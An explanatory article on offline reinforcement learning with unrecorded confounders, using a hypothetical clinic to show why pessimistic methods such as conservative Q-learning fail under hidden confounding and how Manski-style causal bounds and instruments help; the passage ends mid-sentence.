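# Pessimism and causal bounds in offline reinforcement learning with confounded data

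## Learning from past decisions when some of their reasons were not recorded

In offline reinforcement learning, a program learns how to make decisions from a fixed record of past decisions, such as hospital treatments, a retailer's price changes or hours of driving, without trying new ones. Researchers use it where experiments would be slow, expensive or dangerous. It can go wrong because the people who made the decisions often acted on things that nobody wrote down. For example, a doctor might withhold a drug from patients who look frail, but record only that they did not get it. If frailty also slows recovery, the drug looks better in the records than it is, and collecting more records of the same kind would not correct the error.

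One approach is to find the lowest value a decision rule could have in any world that would have produced the same records, then prefer rules whose lowest value is still good. This combines reinforcement learning with causal inference, the study of how to learn about the effects of actions from data.

### States, actions and values

At each step of a reinforcement learning problem, the decision-maker observes a state S, takes an action A, receives a numerical reward Y and moves to a new state S′. In a hospital, the state might be today's test results, the action a dose and the reward a measure of health. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state. If the reward and the next state depend on the past only through the current state and action, the problem is a Markov decision process.

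Actions can pay off late, so researchers judge a policy by a sum of rewards. The value V^π(s) is the expected total reward from following π from state s onwards, where a reward k steps ahead counts γ^k times its size. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The action value Q^π(s, a) is the same total when the first action is a and π chooses all the later ones. The Bellman equation, which bears the name of the mathematician Richard Bellman, ties the two together:

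Q^π(s, a) = E[ Y + γ V^π(S′) | s, a ], where V^π(s) = Σ_a π(a | s) Q^π(s, a)

The value of an action, Q, is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state it leads to. An algorithm can start from a guess for Q, apply this equation repeatedly and converge on the right values. To find the best policy rather than evaluate a given one, it uses the largest Q in the next state instead of the average.

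Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, work this through for a toy shop. Each day the stock is either full or empty, the manager either orders goods or does not, and the profit is 1 or 0. The discount factor γ is 0.9. A choice that matches the stock (order when full, do not order when empty) brings a profit with probability 0.82, and the opposite choice does so with probability 0.18. The example is commercially unrealistic, but the arithmetic is simple. The action value of the matching choice is the expected discounted profit from matching every day, 0.82 / (1 − 0.9) = 8.2. The action value of the opposite choice, if the manager returns to matching the next day, is 0.18 + 0.9 × 8.2 = 7.56. One wrong choice therefore lowers the expected discounted profit by 0.64.

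### Judging a new policy from old records

All of this assumes that the effects of each action are known. An offline learner has only a fixed dataset of transitions collected by a behaviour policy, each consisting of a state, the action taken there, the reward and the next state (*Lifted Bellman Linear Programming for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). The behaviour policy, π_b, is whatever rule produced the recorded decisions, often a person's judgement. The learner evaluates or improves a target policy, which can use only recorded information. Off-policy evaluation estimates the target policy's value from the behaviour policy's data.

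Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020) point out in *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* that evaluating a policy from past decisions is a counterfactual task, because it concerns the rewards that would have followed if another policy had made the decisions. The two standard methods are inverse propensity weighting and dynamic programming. Inverse propensity weighting reweights the recorded rewards. If the behaviour policy took an action a quarter of the time in a given state and the target policy would take it half the time, each such record counts double. Over several steps, the weights multiply. Dynamic programming estimates the rewards and transitions from the data, then applies the Bellman equation backwards from the last step. Both methods need the behaviour policy to have tried, at least occasionally, every action that the target policy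 would take.

Given enough data and no hidden causes, weighting and dynamic programming both give the correct value of a policy. Bareinboim and colleagues check this on a two-decision model of treatment for alcohol dependence, using a policy that starts with behavioural therapy and then adds medication. Both methods return 0.6757, which matches the policy's value in the underlying model to within rounding.

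### A clinic that does not record severity

A hypothetical clinic makes one decision per patient: whether to treat. Half of the patients have a mild form of the disease and half have a severe form. The clinicians can tell which form a patient has, but the data do not record it. They treat 80% of the mild patients and 20% of the severe ones. A mild patient recovers with probability 0.8 if treated and 0.9 if untreated. For a severe patient, the probabilities are 0.2 and 0.3. The treatment therefore lowers the probability of recovery by 0.1 in both groups. The averages per 1,000 patients are as follows.

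| Severity (unrecorded) | Action | Patients | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | Treated | 400 | 320 |
| Mild | Untreated | 100 | 90 |
| Severe | Treated | 100 | 20 |
| Severe | Untreated | 400 | 120 |

Without the severity column, an analyst sees 500 treated patients, of whom 340 recovered, and 500 untreated patients, of whom 210 recovered. The recovery rates are 0.68 with treatment and 0.42 without. But the recovery rate would be 0.5 (the average of 0.8 and 0.2) if the clinic treated everybody, and 0.6 if it treated nobody. Treatment therefore appears to raise the recovery rate by 0.26 when it actually lowers it by 0.1.

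Severity is a hidden confounder, an unrecorded variable U that influenced both the recorded action and its outcome. Both influences are necessary, because if severity had affected recovery but not the clinicians' choice, it would have been ordinary noise, spread evenly over treated and untreated patients. In this clinic, four in five treated patients have mild disease and four in five untreated patients have severe disease, so comparing the two groups largely means comparing mild with severe disease.

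Causal inference separates these two quantities with a notation due to the computer scientist Judea Pearl. E[Y | A=a] is the average outcome among cases in which somebody was seen to take action a. E[Y | do(A=a)] is the average outcome if an outside decision sets the action to a for every case, whatever the original decision-maker would have preferred. Da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, write them, with a recorded state s, as two weighted sums:

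Seeing: E[Y | s, a] = Σ_u E[Y | s, a, u] · P(u | s, a)

Doing: E[Y | s, do(a)] = Σ_u E[Y | s, a, u] · P(u | s)

The two sums differ only in their weights. In the clinic there is no recorded state, and both sums use the same recovery rates for treated patients, 0.8 and 0.2 for the two severities. The sum for seeing weights each rate by the share of treated patients with that severity, which gives 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The sum for doing uses the share of all patients with that severity, which gives 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. Policy learning needs the second figure because a deployed policy applies to all patients. The first is the nominal estimate, which an analyst computes as if there were no hidden confounder.

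Hidden confounding can make a treatment look better or worse than it is. Suppose the clinicians had the opposite habit and treated 20% of mild and 80% of severe patients. The data would then show recovery rates of 0.32 with treatment and 0.78 without, so a slightly harmful treatment would look very harmful. Da Costa Cunha and colleagues describe a similar case in which doctors reserve aggressive treatment for patients they sense are gravely ill, and a treatment that helps appears to hurt. To correct for hidden confounding, one therefore has to know something about how the decision-makers used what they saw, not only that the confounding exists.

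Neither standard evaluation method reveals the problem. The invented clinic's clinicians treated half of all patients, so weighting its records for the policy "treat everybody" doubles the contribution of each treated patient and gives an estimate of 2 × 0.34 = 0.68. Bareinboim and colleagues give a starker case, in which privacy rules hide patients' ages from the learner. The physicians give one drug to the oldest fifth of patients and another to the rest. None of the oldest fifth recover, whichever drug they take. Weighting and dynamic programming both estimate the first drug's recovery rate as 0, but its true rate across all patients is 0.4, which is higher than the second drug's.

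### Two clinics with the same file

More patients would not help the analyst, because a second clinic, where severity plays no part, could produce a file with the same proportions as the clinic with hidden severity, at any sample size. Staff at this second clinic toss a coin to decide whom to treat. Treatment there really does give a recovery rate of 0.68, and no treatment a rate of 0.42. Of every 1,000 patients, the staff treat 500, of whom 340 recover, and leave 500 untreated, of whom 210 recover.

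| | Hidden-severity clinic | Coin-toss clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded recovery, treated patients | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| Recorded recovery, untreated patients | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Recovery under the clinicians' own decisions | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Recovery if everybody were treated | 0.5 | 0.68 |
| Recovery if nobody were treated | 0.6 | 0.42 |

The best policy in one clinic is the worst in the other. The analyst cannot determine which clinic produced the file with any statistical test, because a test uses only the data in the file.

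A value is identified if unlimited data, together with the assumptions, would determine it exactly. The value of the clinic's "treat everybody" policy is not identified. Namkoong and colleagues write that under arbitrary hidden confounding, many different values of the target policy are consistent with the observed data. Often the data still rule out some values, and then they partially identify the value by narrowing it to a set. For the clinic's policy, that set is an interval containing both 0.5 and 0.68.

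The third row of the table, the clinicians' own recovery rate, is an exception because the analyst can calculate it from the file without any causal assumption, as long as future patients resemble past ones. It is (340 + 210) / 1,000 = 0.55 in both clinics and serves as a benchmark. An analyst who trusts the nominal estimates would recommend treating everyone in the hidden-severity clinic and predict a recovery rate of 0.68. The actual rate would be 0.5, which is lower than the 0.55 the clinicians achieved unaided.

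The benchmark is the clinicians' own performance, though, not that of a program that picks treatments at random in the same proportions. Suppose that in the clinic with hidden ages, the first drug's recovery rate exceeds the second's by 0.1. The physicians achieve a recovery rate of 0.3, and the program achieves 0.32. The program does better here because the physicians gave the better drug to the patients whom that drug could not help. Physicians who used their private knowledge well would do better than the program. In the invented clinic, such a program would also achieve 0.55, but only because the treatment lowers recovery by the same 0.1 in mild and severe patients.

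### When decisions come in sequence

With many decisions the hidden variable can distort two things at every step: the reward and the next state. Li, Zhang and Bareinboim (2025), in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, define the confounded Markov decision process to capture this. It consists of spaces of states, actions, rewards and hidden variables, a probability distribution over the hidden variables, and three functions. At each step t the following happens:

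1. The environment draws a hidden value U_t.
2. The behaviour policy picks the action from the state and the hidden value, A_t = f_A(S_t, U_t).
3. The reward follows from all three, Y_t = f_Y(S_t, A_t, U_t), and so does the next state, S_{t+1} = f_S(S_t, A_t, U_t).

The dataset contains the states, actions and rewards but not U_t. Deploying a target policy π means replacing f_A with π(a | s) and leaving f_Y and f_S unchanged. Without confounding, the recorded frequencies P(s′ | s, a) and P(y | s, a) are the true transition and reward probabilities, so every term in the Bellman equation is available from the data. With confounding, these frequencies average over U_t with the wrong weights, as in the clinic, and the Bellman equation propagates the error in each state to all the states that lead to it.

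In a partially observable process, the decision-maker sees only a noisy signal of the true state. Da Costa Cunha and colleagues distinguish this from a confounded process by how the actions in the data were chosen. If the behaviour policy that produced the data did not use the missing information, the problem is harder, but observing an action still predicts the same outcomes as taking it. These predictions can differ when the behaviour policy used information that the learner lacks.

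In the full model of the toy shop, handling errors that nobody logs affect the manager's order, the day's profit and the next day's stock. The manager earns 0.1 a day on average, or 1 in total after discounting. In the records, the average profit is 0.1 for every combination of stock and order, so the nominal estimate for any rule is also 1, and ordering seems not to matter. In fact, the matching rule earns 8.2 and its opposite earns 1.8. The profit records would look the same if profit were pure luck. Bareinboim and colleagues prove that every confounded decision process of this form has a counterpart with the same observed rewards and transitions but different effects of the actions.

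The assumption that rules all this out has several names, including "no unmeasured confounders" and sequential ignorability. Namkoong and colleagues define the latter using potential outcomes, which are the states and rewards that would occur under each possible sequence of actions, only one of which is ever taken. A policy satisfies sequential ignorability if, given the recorded history so far, its action at each step is independent of all the potential outcomes still to come. In other words, someone who knows the recorded history learns nothing more about how the case would go from seeing which action was chosen. A target policy meets this condition automatically because it chooses actions using only the recorded history and perhaps a random number generator, but whether the behaviour policy met it is always an open question.

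The condition clearly holds if staff assigned treatments at random, or if a computer program made the decisions and the file holds every input the program used, because no hidden reason can then have influenced the action. Bareinboim and colleagues prove more generally that data from any policy that acts only on recorded variables satisfy the condition. The analyst can also make the condition fail. If the clinicians relied on a test result that is in the file, and the analyst drops that column to simplify the problem, the test result becomes a hidden confounder in every later analysis.

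### Where the unrecorded reasons come from

Most of the examples come from medicine. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of the theory, contrasts the patient features recorded in the chart with the doctor's clinical intuition or private information, which are not recorded. Namkoong and colleagues mention what clinicians learn by looking at patients and talking to them, as well as illnesses missing from the hospital's records. Undiagnosed heart failure, for instance, can delay the recognition of sepsis and therefore the antibiotics. Liao, Ren and Yang (2026), in *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding*, add the move to comfort care near the end of life. Staff withdraw treatment because the goal has changed, but the file shows only that treatment stopped, so a program that learns from it may recommend withdrawal for patients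 who could have recovered.

The same pattern occurs in business. Liao and colleagues point to pricing and inventory decisions that reflect a manager's reading of the market. Namkoong and colleagues give an example from finance, where a person may screen new clients for fraud using information that is not logged, and automated rules then make later decisions using only logged features. In that case only the early screening decision is confounded, which is a much milder problem than confounding at every step.

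The reasons for a machine's decisions can also go unrecorded, because a demonstrator may have better sensors than the learner. *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* (2026) calls this sensory mismatch. Li and colleagues built an example from the video game Pong, in which two players hit a ball back and forth. Their demonstrator is a trained program that sees the whole screen and plays optimally, while the learner watches recordings with the opponent and the score masked out. The demonstrator tends to play the ball to the centre only when the opponent is stuck in a corner and cannot reach it, so in the masked recordings, shots to the centre seem to win in general.

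Li and colleagues trained two versions of the deep Q-network, a standard algorithm that estimates action values with a neural network, on the masked recordings. Neither learned to play effectively, even though one had a memory of past frames. A third network, which learned by playing the masked game without recordings, also failed, so part of the difficulty comes from the mask rather than the confounding. But Li and colleagues report that learning was worse with the recordings than without them, even though the recorded player was optimal.

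## Why ordinary pessimism does not correct for hidden causes

Most offline reinforcement learning algorithms deliberately lower their value estimates to allow for sampling error and sparse data. This statistical pessimism does not protect against hidden confounders, because the correction shrinks as the data grow while the error from confounding stays the same.

### Why the best-looking action tends to be overrated

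The average of a few recorded rewards can be well above or below an action's true value. These errors cancel out over many datasets if the action is chosen in advance, but not if the learner picks the action with the highest average, because overestimating an action's value makes it more likely to be picked.

*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) illustrates overestimation with a single decision whose rewards have noise of variance 1, so the average of N records has a standard error of 1/√N. If two actions are both worth 0, and the data hold 10,000 records of one and a single record of the other, the first average will be almost exactly 0 and the second will be positive half the time. A learner that picks the action with the higher average will estimate its value at about 0.4, averaged over many such datasets, when the true value is 0. The overestimate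 grows with the number of rarely tried actions, because the learner picks the one with the largest positive error.

Jin and colleagues call this effect "spurious correlation" because the learner's choice and the errors in its estimates depend on the same data. It differs from hidden confounding because it occurs even in perfectly randomised data and disappears once every action has enough records.

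In a sequence of decisions, the errors spread because the Bellman equation for the best policy uses the largest Q in the next state. One overestimated action therefore raises the value of every state that leads to it. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar et al., 2020) describes a further problem with neural networks, which also return values for actions that never appear in the data for a given state. Training pushes the policy towards whichever of these actions have wrongly high values. An online learner would try such an action and see the actual reward, but an offline learner cannot.

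### Lower confidence bounds

The usual remedy is to rank actions by the low end of a confidence interval instead of its middle. In the example with two worthless actions, a penalty of 2/√N lowers the first estimate by 0.02 and the second by 2. The learner now chooses the action with a single record only if that record's reward is nearly 2 or more, which happens about one time in forty.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025), a survey of the theory, gives a short proof that this works. Let R(a) be the true average reward of action a and R⁻(a) its lower confidence bound. Let a* be the best action and â the one with the highest lower bound. If every interval contains the true value, then:

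R(a*) − R(â) ≤ R(a*) − R⁻(â) ≤ R(a*) − R⁻(a*)

The left-hand inequality holds because R⁻(â) is no higher than R(â), and the right-hand one holds because â has the highest lower bound. The learner therefore loses at most the amount by which it underestimates the best action. Errors about the other actions do not affect this limit, however few records those actions have.

Online learners instead raise their estimates of uncertain actions so that they try them and collect informative data, as *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* explains. An offline learner collects no new data, so nothing would correct the raised estimates.

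### Pessimistic value iteration and coverage

Jin and colleagues extend the idea to many decisions with an algorithm called pessimistic value iteration. It assumes H steps with rewards between 0 and 1, and works backwards from the last step. At each step h the algorithm does the following:

1. It estimates, for each state and action, the expected reward plus the value of the next state.
2. It subtracts a penalty Γ_h(s, a), large enough to exceed the estimation error everywhere with high probability.
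3. It cuts the result off at 0 and at the largest total reward still possible, H − h + 1.
4. It chooses the action with the highest remaining value in each state and passes that value back to the step before.

If the penalties do exceed the errors, the learned policy π̂ falls short of the best policy π* by a limited amount:

V^π*(s₁) − V^π̂(s₁) ≤ 2 Σ_h E_π*[ Γ_h(s_h, a_h) ]

The sum runs over the states and actions that the best policy would visit. The factor of 2 appears because an estimate may already be too low by Γ before the algorithm subtracts another Γ. For a small table of states and actions, the penalty is β / √(N + 1), where N is the number of records of that state and action at that step, and β depends on the size of the problem and the desired confidence. *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures* (2025) describes a less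 severe penalty that uses the estimated variance of the outcome rather than its largest possible range.

How much data this takes depends on coverage, meaning how well the data include the states and actions that a policy would reach. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* measures coverage with a coefficient C_π, the largest ratio between how often policy π would visit a state and action and how often the data do. The error in the policy's value is then at most proportional to √(C_π / n) for n records, so raising the coefficient from 1 to 10 loosens this bound as much as losing nine tenths of the data. Without pessimism, the guarantee requires good coverage of every policy that the learner might choose, which is often impossible. For example, if each of 20 decisions has two options and every sequence leads somewhere different, there are over a million paths, and any dataset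 must cover some of them badly.

With pessimism, the data need to cover only one good policy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls this the key advantage of the method. Even if the best policy is missing from the data, the learner can perform about as well as the best policy the data cover.

### Conservative Q-learning

Confidence intervals are hard to compute for a neural network, so Kumar and colleagues put the pessimism into the training objective instead. Their algorithm, conservative Q-learning or CQL, looks for the Q that minimises

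α ( E_{a∼π}[Q(s, a)] − E_{a∼π_b}[Q(s, a)] ) + ½ E[ (Q(s, a) − target)² ]

where the target is the recorded reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The squared term fits Q to the data. The term with α lowers Q for actions that the target policy π favours and raises it for actions that the behaviour policy π_b took. For a single decision, setting the derivative to zero gives

Q(a) = nominal estimate − α ( π(a) / π_b(a) − 1 )

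An action's estimated value falls by α if the target policy takes the action twice as often as the behaviour policy, and does not change if both take it equally often. A simpler penalty without the π_b term lowers the value of every action, and *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), an early review, notes that this penalty tends to underestimate values too much.

Kumar and colleagues prove that, if α is large enough, CQL's estimate of a policy's value is below the true value with high probability. The α required is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of records per state. They add that an extremely small α is enough with unlimited data. In their experiments, CQL often achieved two to five times the return of earlier methods.

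### The debate in 2025 and 2026

Pessimism is still the standard approach. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) calls it a central principle of offline reinforcement learning and finds a version of it in language-model training, where part of the update pulls the model towards the policy that generated its training data. Researchers currently disagree about how much pessimism a learner needs.

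*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) replaces the worst case with an average over many plausible models of the environment. It illustrates the difference with two slot machines. All the data come from one machine, which pays out half the time. A sufficiently pessimistic learner always plays that machine, even if the other pays better. The paper's learner briefly tries the other machine after deployment and switches if it pays better. Across 33 benchmark datasets, the method is on par with the leading pessimistic algorithms and does best on low-quality data. *Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Sampling* (2026) also drops pessimism, on the grounds that it may hurt generalisation.

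Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2026), in *Generalization in offline RL*, argue that the amount of pessimism matters less than its pattern. They trained networks to control a robot arm in four orientations and tested them in others. Networks whose training values were too low by the same large amount in equivalent orientations still performed almost optimally. Networks trained with uneven pessimism never did better, and they did worse as the pessimism grew.

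Benchmark scores are inconclusive. *A Clean Slate for Offline RL* (Jackson, Berdica et al., 2025) reports that no method does well on all datasets, and that many published results rely on undocumented tuning in the live environment. The proofs do not fully apply to large neural networks either, because the usual ways of estimating a network's uncertainty break the guarantee.

The debate over pessimism is about scarce data, not hidden confounding. Ni and colleagues, for instance, define a behaviour policy as one that chooses actions using only the recorded history. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) notes that most of the reinforcement learning literature leaves out hidden confounders.

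### The premise that confounding breaks

The guarantee of statistical pessimism is an argument with two premises:

- **Convergence:** with unlimited records, the nominal estimate approaches the true effect of taking the action.
- **Penalty:** at the actual sample size, the penalty is at least as large as the distance between the estimate and its limit.
- **Conclusion:** the estimate minus the penalty is no higher than the true value.

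Confounding leaves the penalty premise alone and breaks the convergence premise. The error in an estimate has two parts:

estimate − true value = (estimate − nominal limit) + (nominal limit − true value)

The first bracket is sampling error, which shrinks roughly as 1/√n, and the penalty covers it. The second is confounding bias, which does not depend on n. In the clinic with hidden severity, the bias is 0.68 − 0.5 = 0.18 for treatment and 0.42 − 0.6 = −0.18 for no treatment.

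Jin and colleagues state the convergence premise explicitly and call it compliance. It requires that, given the recorded state and action, rewards and next states have the same probabilities in the data as in the decision problem to be solved. They call this a minimal assumption, and in one respect it is, because the data collector may choose actions in any way, even adversarially. But the choices must not carry hidden information about the outcome. The hidden-severity clinic violates this condition, but the coin-toss clinic satisfies it, and pessimistic value iteration would find a good policy there.

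Statistical pessimism can sound like a causal bound, because both take a worst case over everything that fits the data. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* writes one form of it as choosing the policy with the best return under the worst model in a set:

max over π, min over models M that fit the data, of the value of π in M

The difference is which models the set contains. Here every M is an ordinary Markov decision process, in which the recorded frequencies are also the effects of the actions. As the data grow, the set shrinks toward the nominal model, at least for the states and actions in the data. The hidden-severity clinic would produce the same data, but it is never in the set because none of the models has a variable for severity. Averaging over such models, as Ni and colleagues do, also excludes it.

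### The clinic with more and more patients

Suppose an analyst has n treated and n untreated patients and subtracts 1/√n from each group's recovery rate. The table gives the resulting lower bounds when the sample matches the clinic's long-run proportions. The last two columns show how often, over repeated samples, the treatment bound would be true in each of the two clinics that could have produced the file.

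| Patients per action | Bound, treatment | Bound, no treatment | True in coin-toss clinic | True in hidden-severity clinic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.48 | 0.22 | 99% | 57% |
| 100 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 99% | 6% |
| 10,000 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 98% | 0% |

In the coin-toss clinic, the penalty works at every sample size. In the hidden-severity clinic, where the true recovery rate with treatment is 0.5, the bound of 0.48 is valid only because the allowance for sampling error happens to exceed the bias. With 31 or more patients per action, the bound is too high. With 10,000, the analyst has every statistical reason to trust the bound, but it is too high by 0.17.

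The recommendation is wrong throughout. Both actions receive the same penalty, so treatment still leads by 0.26, the same margin as without pessimism. The guarantee on the loss also fails. With 10,000 patients per action, the recovery rate should be within 2/√n = 0.02 of the best achievable, but treating everybody gives 0.5 when treating nobody would give 0.6.

The experimental evidence for this point is weaker than the argument for it. *Confounding Robust Continuous Control via Automatic Reward Shaping* calls hidden confounding "orthogonal" to the coverage problem that CQL addresses, and tests CQL on 18 simulated robot tasks. The experimenters hid some of the robot's sensor readings from the learner but not from the demonstrators who produced the data. They then used CQL's learned values as extra reward signals for a second learner, which trained online in the simulator. This second learner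 averaged 0.85 times the score of a learner without the extra signals. In one version of a hopping task, the average return was 3,321 without the signals and 1,038 with them.

These results fit the argument, but they are not a direct test of offline learning with CQL, because the second learner could practise. Values that are too low, or too low by uneven amounts, might also make poor reward signals even without confounding. The results also varied across tasks, and in a few the CQL signals helped slightly.

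### Could pessimism help anyway?

Pessimism favours actions that appear often in the data. *Exclusively Penalized Q-learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that a larger α makes a CQL policy choose recorded actions more often. If experts produced the data, their common choices may be good ones, and staying close to them could limit the damage from confounding.

That can happen by accident. Suppose the clinicians treated only 8% of mild and 2% of severe patients. Of 1,000 patients, they would treat 50, of whom 34 recover (0.68), and leave 950 untreated, of whom 561 recover (0.59). With a penalty of 1/√n, the bounds are 0.54 for treatment and 0.56 for no treatment, so the learner correctly recommends treating nobody. But this result depends on having few treated patients. With 10,000 patients in the same proportions, the bounds are about 0.64 and 0.58, and the learner recommends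 treating everybody. The recommendation changes at about 1,500 patients. In the original clinic, both actions are equally common, and pessimism does not help at any sample size.

A second proposal is to use a larger penalty that never shrinks. Subtracting a constant 0.18 from both recovery rates, on top of the allowance for sampling error, would make the bound for treatment valid. Treatment would still rank first, because the same constant is subtracted from both estimates. To reverse the ranking, the analyst would have to penalise treatment by at least 0.26 more than no treatment, and the file does not show which action to penalise more.

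CQL with a fixed α behaves slightly differently, because its penalty depends on the policy. In the original clinic, with unlimited data, its value for a policy that treats a share p of patients at random is

0.42 + 0.26p − α(2p − 1)²

If α is below 0.065, the policy with the highest value treats everybody. At α = 0.13 it treats 75% of patients, and for very large α it treats just over half. The clinicians treated half. As α increases, the true recovery rate rises from 0.5 to almost 0.55, because the policy treats about as often as the clinicians did, though it does not learn to choose the same patients. Treating nobody would be best, but no value of α produces a policy that treats fewer than half of the patients.

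Large penalties can also hurt performance where there is no confounding. *Semi-pessimistic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that the learned policy's possible shortfall grows with the distance between the lower bound and the true value. The penalties add up over many decisions. With a discount factor of 0.9, subtracting 0.18 from every reward lowers the value of a policy by 1.8, when the largest possible value is 10.

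One could tune the constant by running several policies in the real environment. This would expose a false bound, because deployment measures the effect of acting. Jackson and colleagues found this kind of tuning behind many published scores, but it is no longer learning from a fixed record. Tuning on the file alone cannot work, because the file does not show whether it came from the coin-toss clinic, which needs a constant of 0, or the hidden-severity clinic, which needs 0.18.

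Using a constant penalty therefore means assuming, without saying so, that hidden causes distort no action's value by more than that constant. Clinicians would find this assumption hard to judge because the distortion depends on both how strongly severity influenced treatment and how strongly it affects recovery. They may be better able to say how much severity could have changed the odds of treatment, and an analyst can calculate a bound from that.

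Researchers who work on both confounding and sampling error correct for them separately. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Instrumental Variables in Confounded Markov Decision Processes* (Fu, Qi and colleagues, 2022) and *Pessimism in the Face of Confounders* (Lu, Min and colleagues, 2024) first use extra recorded variables to identify a policy's value despite the confounding, then apply pessimism to the remaining sampling error.

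## Bounds on the value of a single decision

The clinic's file rules out some values of the recovery rate under treatment but does not determine the rate. For example, the rate cannot be below 0.34, because 340 of every 1,000 patients received the treatment and recovered.

The identified set contains every value compatible with the data and the assumptions. For an average reward, it is usually an interval. A lower bound is valid if the true value cannot lie below it, and sharp if no higher number is a valid lower bound. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (Hess, Frauen and colleagues, 2025) applies this definition of sharpness to the value of a policy. Without further assumptions, 0.2 is a valid lower bound for the clinic's "treat everybody" policy, and 0.34 is the sharp one. Hess and colleagues warn that a loose bound can make a policy too conservative,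 because the learner then avoids actions due to dangers that the data already rule out.

### All the worlds that fit the file

*Foundation Models for Partial Causal Identification* (Bellot and Dhir, 2026) defines the sharp bounds on a quantity as its minimum and maximum over all causal models that would produce the recorded frequencies. There are infinitely many such models, but if the action and the outcome have only two values each, eight types of patient are enough to represent them all. A patient may recover with or without treatment, only with it, only without it, or never. For each of these four possibilities, the clinicians either treated the patient or did not, which gives eight types.

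In the file, 34% of all patients were treated and recovered, 16% were treated and did not recover, 21% recovered untreated and 29% stayed ill untreated. The recovery rate under "treat everybody" is the share of patients who would recover if treated. The treated patients contribute 34 percentage points to it, whatever would have happened to the others. The data don't show how many untreated patients would have recovered with treatment, because treatment might have prevented some of the recoveries and cured some of those who stayed ill. The rate is therefore lowest, at 0.34, if none of the untreated half would have recovered with treatment, and highest, at 0.84, if all of them would have.

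### Bounds with no limit on the confounder

Manski (1990), in *Nonparametric Bounds on Treatment Effects*, published this argument for rewards in general, and the epidemiologist James Robins had published similar bounds in 1989. Suppose that rewards always lie between L and H. The average reward from taking action a in state s is then a mixture of two groups:

E[Y | s, do(a)] = π_b(a | s) · E[Y | s, a] + (1 − π_b(a | s)) · m

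The first group consists of the cases in which the decision-maker took action a, and the data show its average reward. The second group consists of all other cases, and m is the average reward that action a would have brought them. The data contain nothing about m, but it must lie between L and H. Putting in these two extremes gives the bounds, and the distance between them is

width = (H − L) · (1 − π_b(a | s))

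In the clinic, the bounds are 0.34 to 0.84 for treatment and 0.21 to 0.71 for no treatment, each with a width of 0.5. Rarer actions have wider bounds. If doctors chose each of 20 doses equally often, the interval for each dose would cover 95% of the possible range.

These bounds can never show which of two actions is better. The difference between the clinic's two recovery rates could be anything from 0.34 − 0.71 = −0.37 to 0.84 − 0.21 = 0.63. The interval contains zero for any dataset, because the data are always consistent with every patient having the same outcome under either action.

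The width of the bounds does not depend on the number of records. In *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences* (1992), Manski shows that the bounds are easy to estimate from a finite sample. For the lower bound, an analyst replaces the reward with L in every case in which another action was taken, then computes an ordinary average. Bellot and Dhir trained a neural network to estimate identified sets for questions about two binary variables. As the number of records rose from 10 to 400, the network's average interval narrowed only from 0.70 to 0.63. The average interval from a slower statistical method narrowed from 0.92 to 0.63.

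Bounding the average reward requires known limits on the reward. If a reward such as profit has no lower limit, m could be arbitrarily low, so the average has no lower bound. Manski points out that the median is easier to bound. It has finite bounds whenever the data show the outcome for more than half of the population, because the remaining cases cannot move the median beyond certain recorded values.

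### What an instrument or a causal diagram adds

An instrument is a recorded variable that influences the action, affects the outcome only through the action, and is independent of the hidden confounder. Suppose the hidden-severity clinic assigns each patient at random to one of two teams. The first team treats 95% of mild and 35% of severe patients, and the second treats 65% of mild and 5% of severe patients. The combined file is the same as before except for a new column that records the team.

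Because patients were assigned to the two teams at random, the recovery rate under "treat everybody" is the same for both teams' patients. Each team's records therefore give valid bounds on the same number, and Manski keeps only the values that fall within both sets of bounds.

| | First team's records | Second team's records | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everybody | 0.415 to 0.765 | 0.265 to 0.915 | 0.415 to 0.765 |
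| Treat nobody | 0.12 to 0.77 | 0.30 to 0.65 | 0.30 to 0.65 |

The width falls from 0.5 to 0.35. For treatment, the first team's records alone determine the interval, because that team left only 35% of its patients untreated. But if the first team also nursed its patients better, the team would affect recovery directly, and the combined interval could exclude the true value.

Alexander Balke and Judea Pearl found the sharp bounds for this kind of problem in 1997. They sorted patients into 16 types according to how each would respond to the instrument and to the treatment, then found the lowest and highest values that the possible proportions of the types allow. In the example with two teams, their method gives the same intervals as the table, but in other cases its intervals are narrower.

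A causal diagram can express an instrument, among other assumptions. An arrow means that one variable directly affects another, and a double-headed arrow means that two variables may share a hidden cause. Each missing arrow is an assumption that removes some worlds from the comparison. If the diagram has no double-headed arrow between action and outcome, and the outcome does not influence the action, the hidden-severity clinic is ruled out and the nominal estimate is correct. Bellot and Dhir describe how to train their network on diagrams together with data, so that one network could compute bounds under many assumptions.

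### Limiting how strongly the hidden variable can act

Without assumptions, the worst-case recovery rate under treatment is 0.34, which would require clinicians to have treated every patient who would recover if treated. Real clinicians cannot predict outcomes that well. A sensitivity model makes this judgement precise by limiting how strongly hidden information can have influenced their choices.

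The limit concerns the odds of an action, which are the probability of taking it divided by the probability of not taking it. The marginal sensitivity model, which the statistician Zhiqiang Tan proposed in 2006, compares the odds given the recorded state and the hidden variable with the odds given the recorded state alone:

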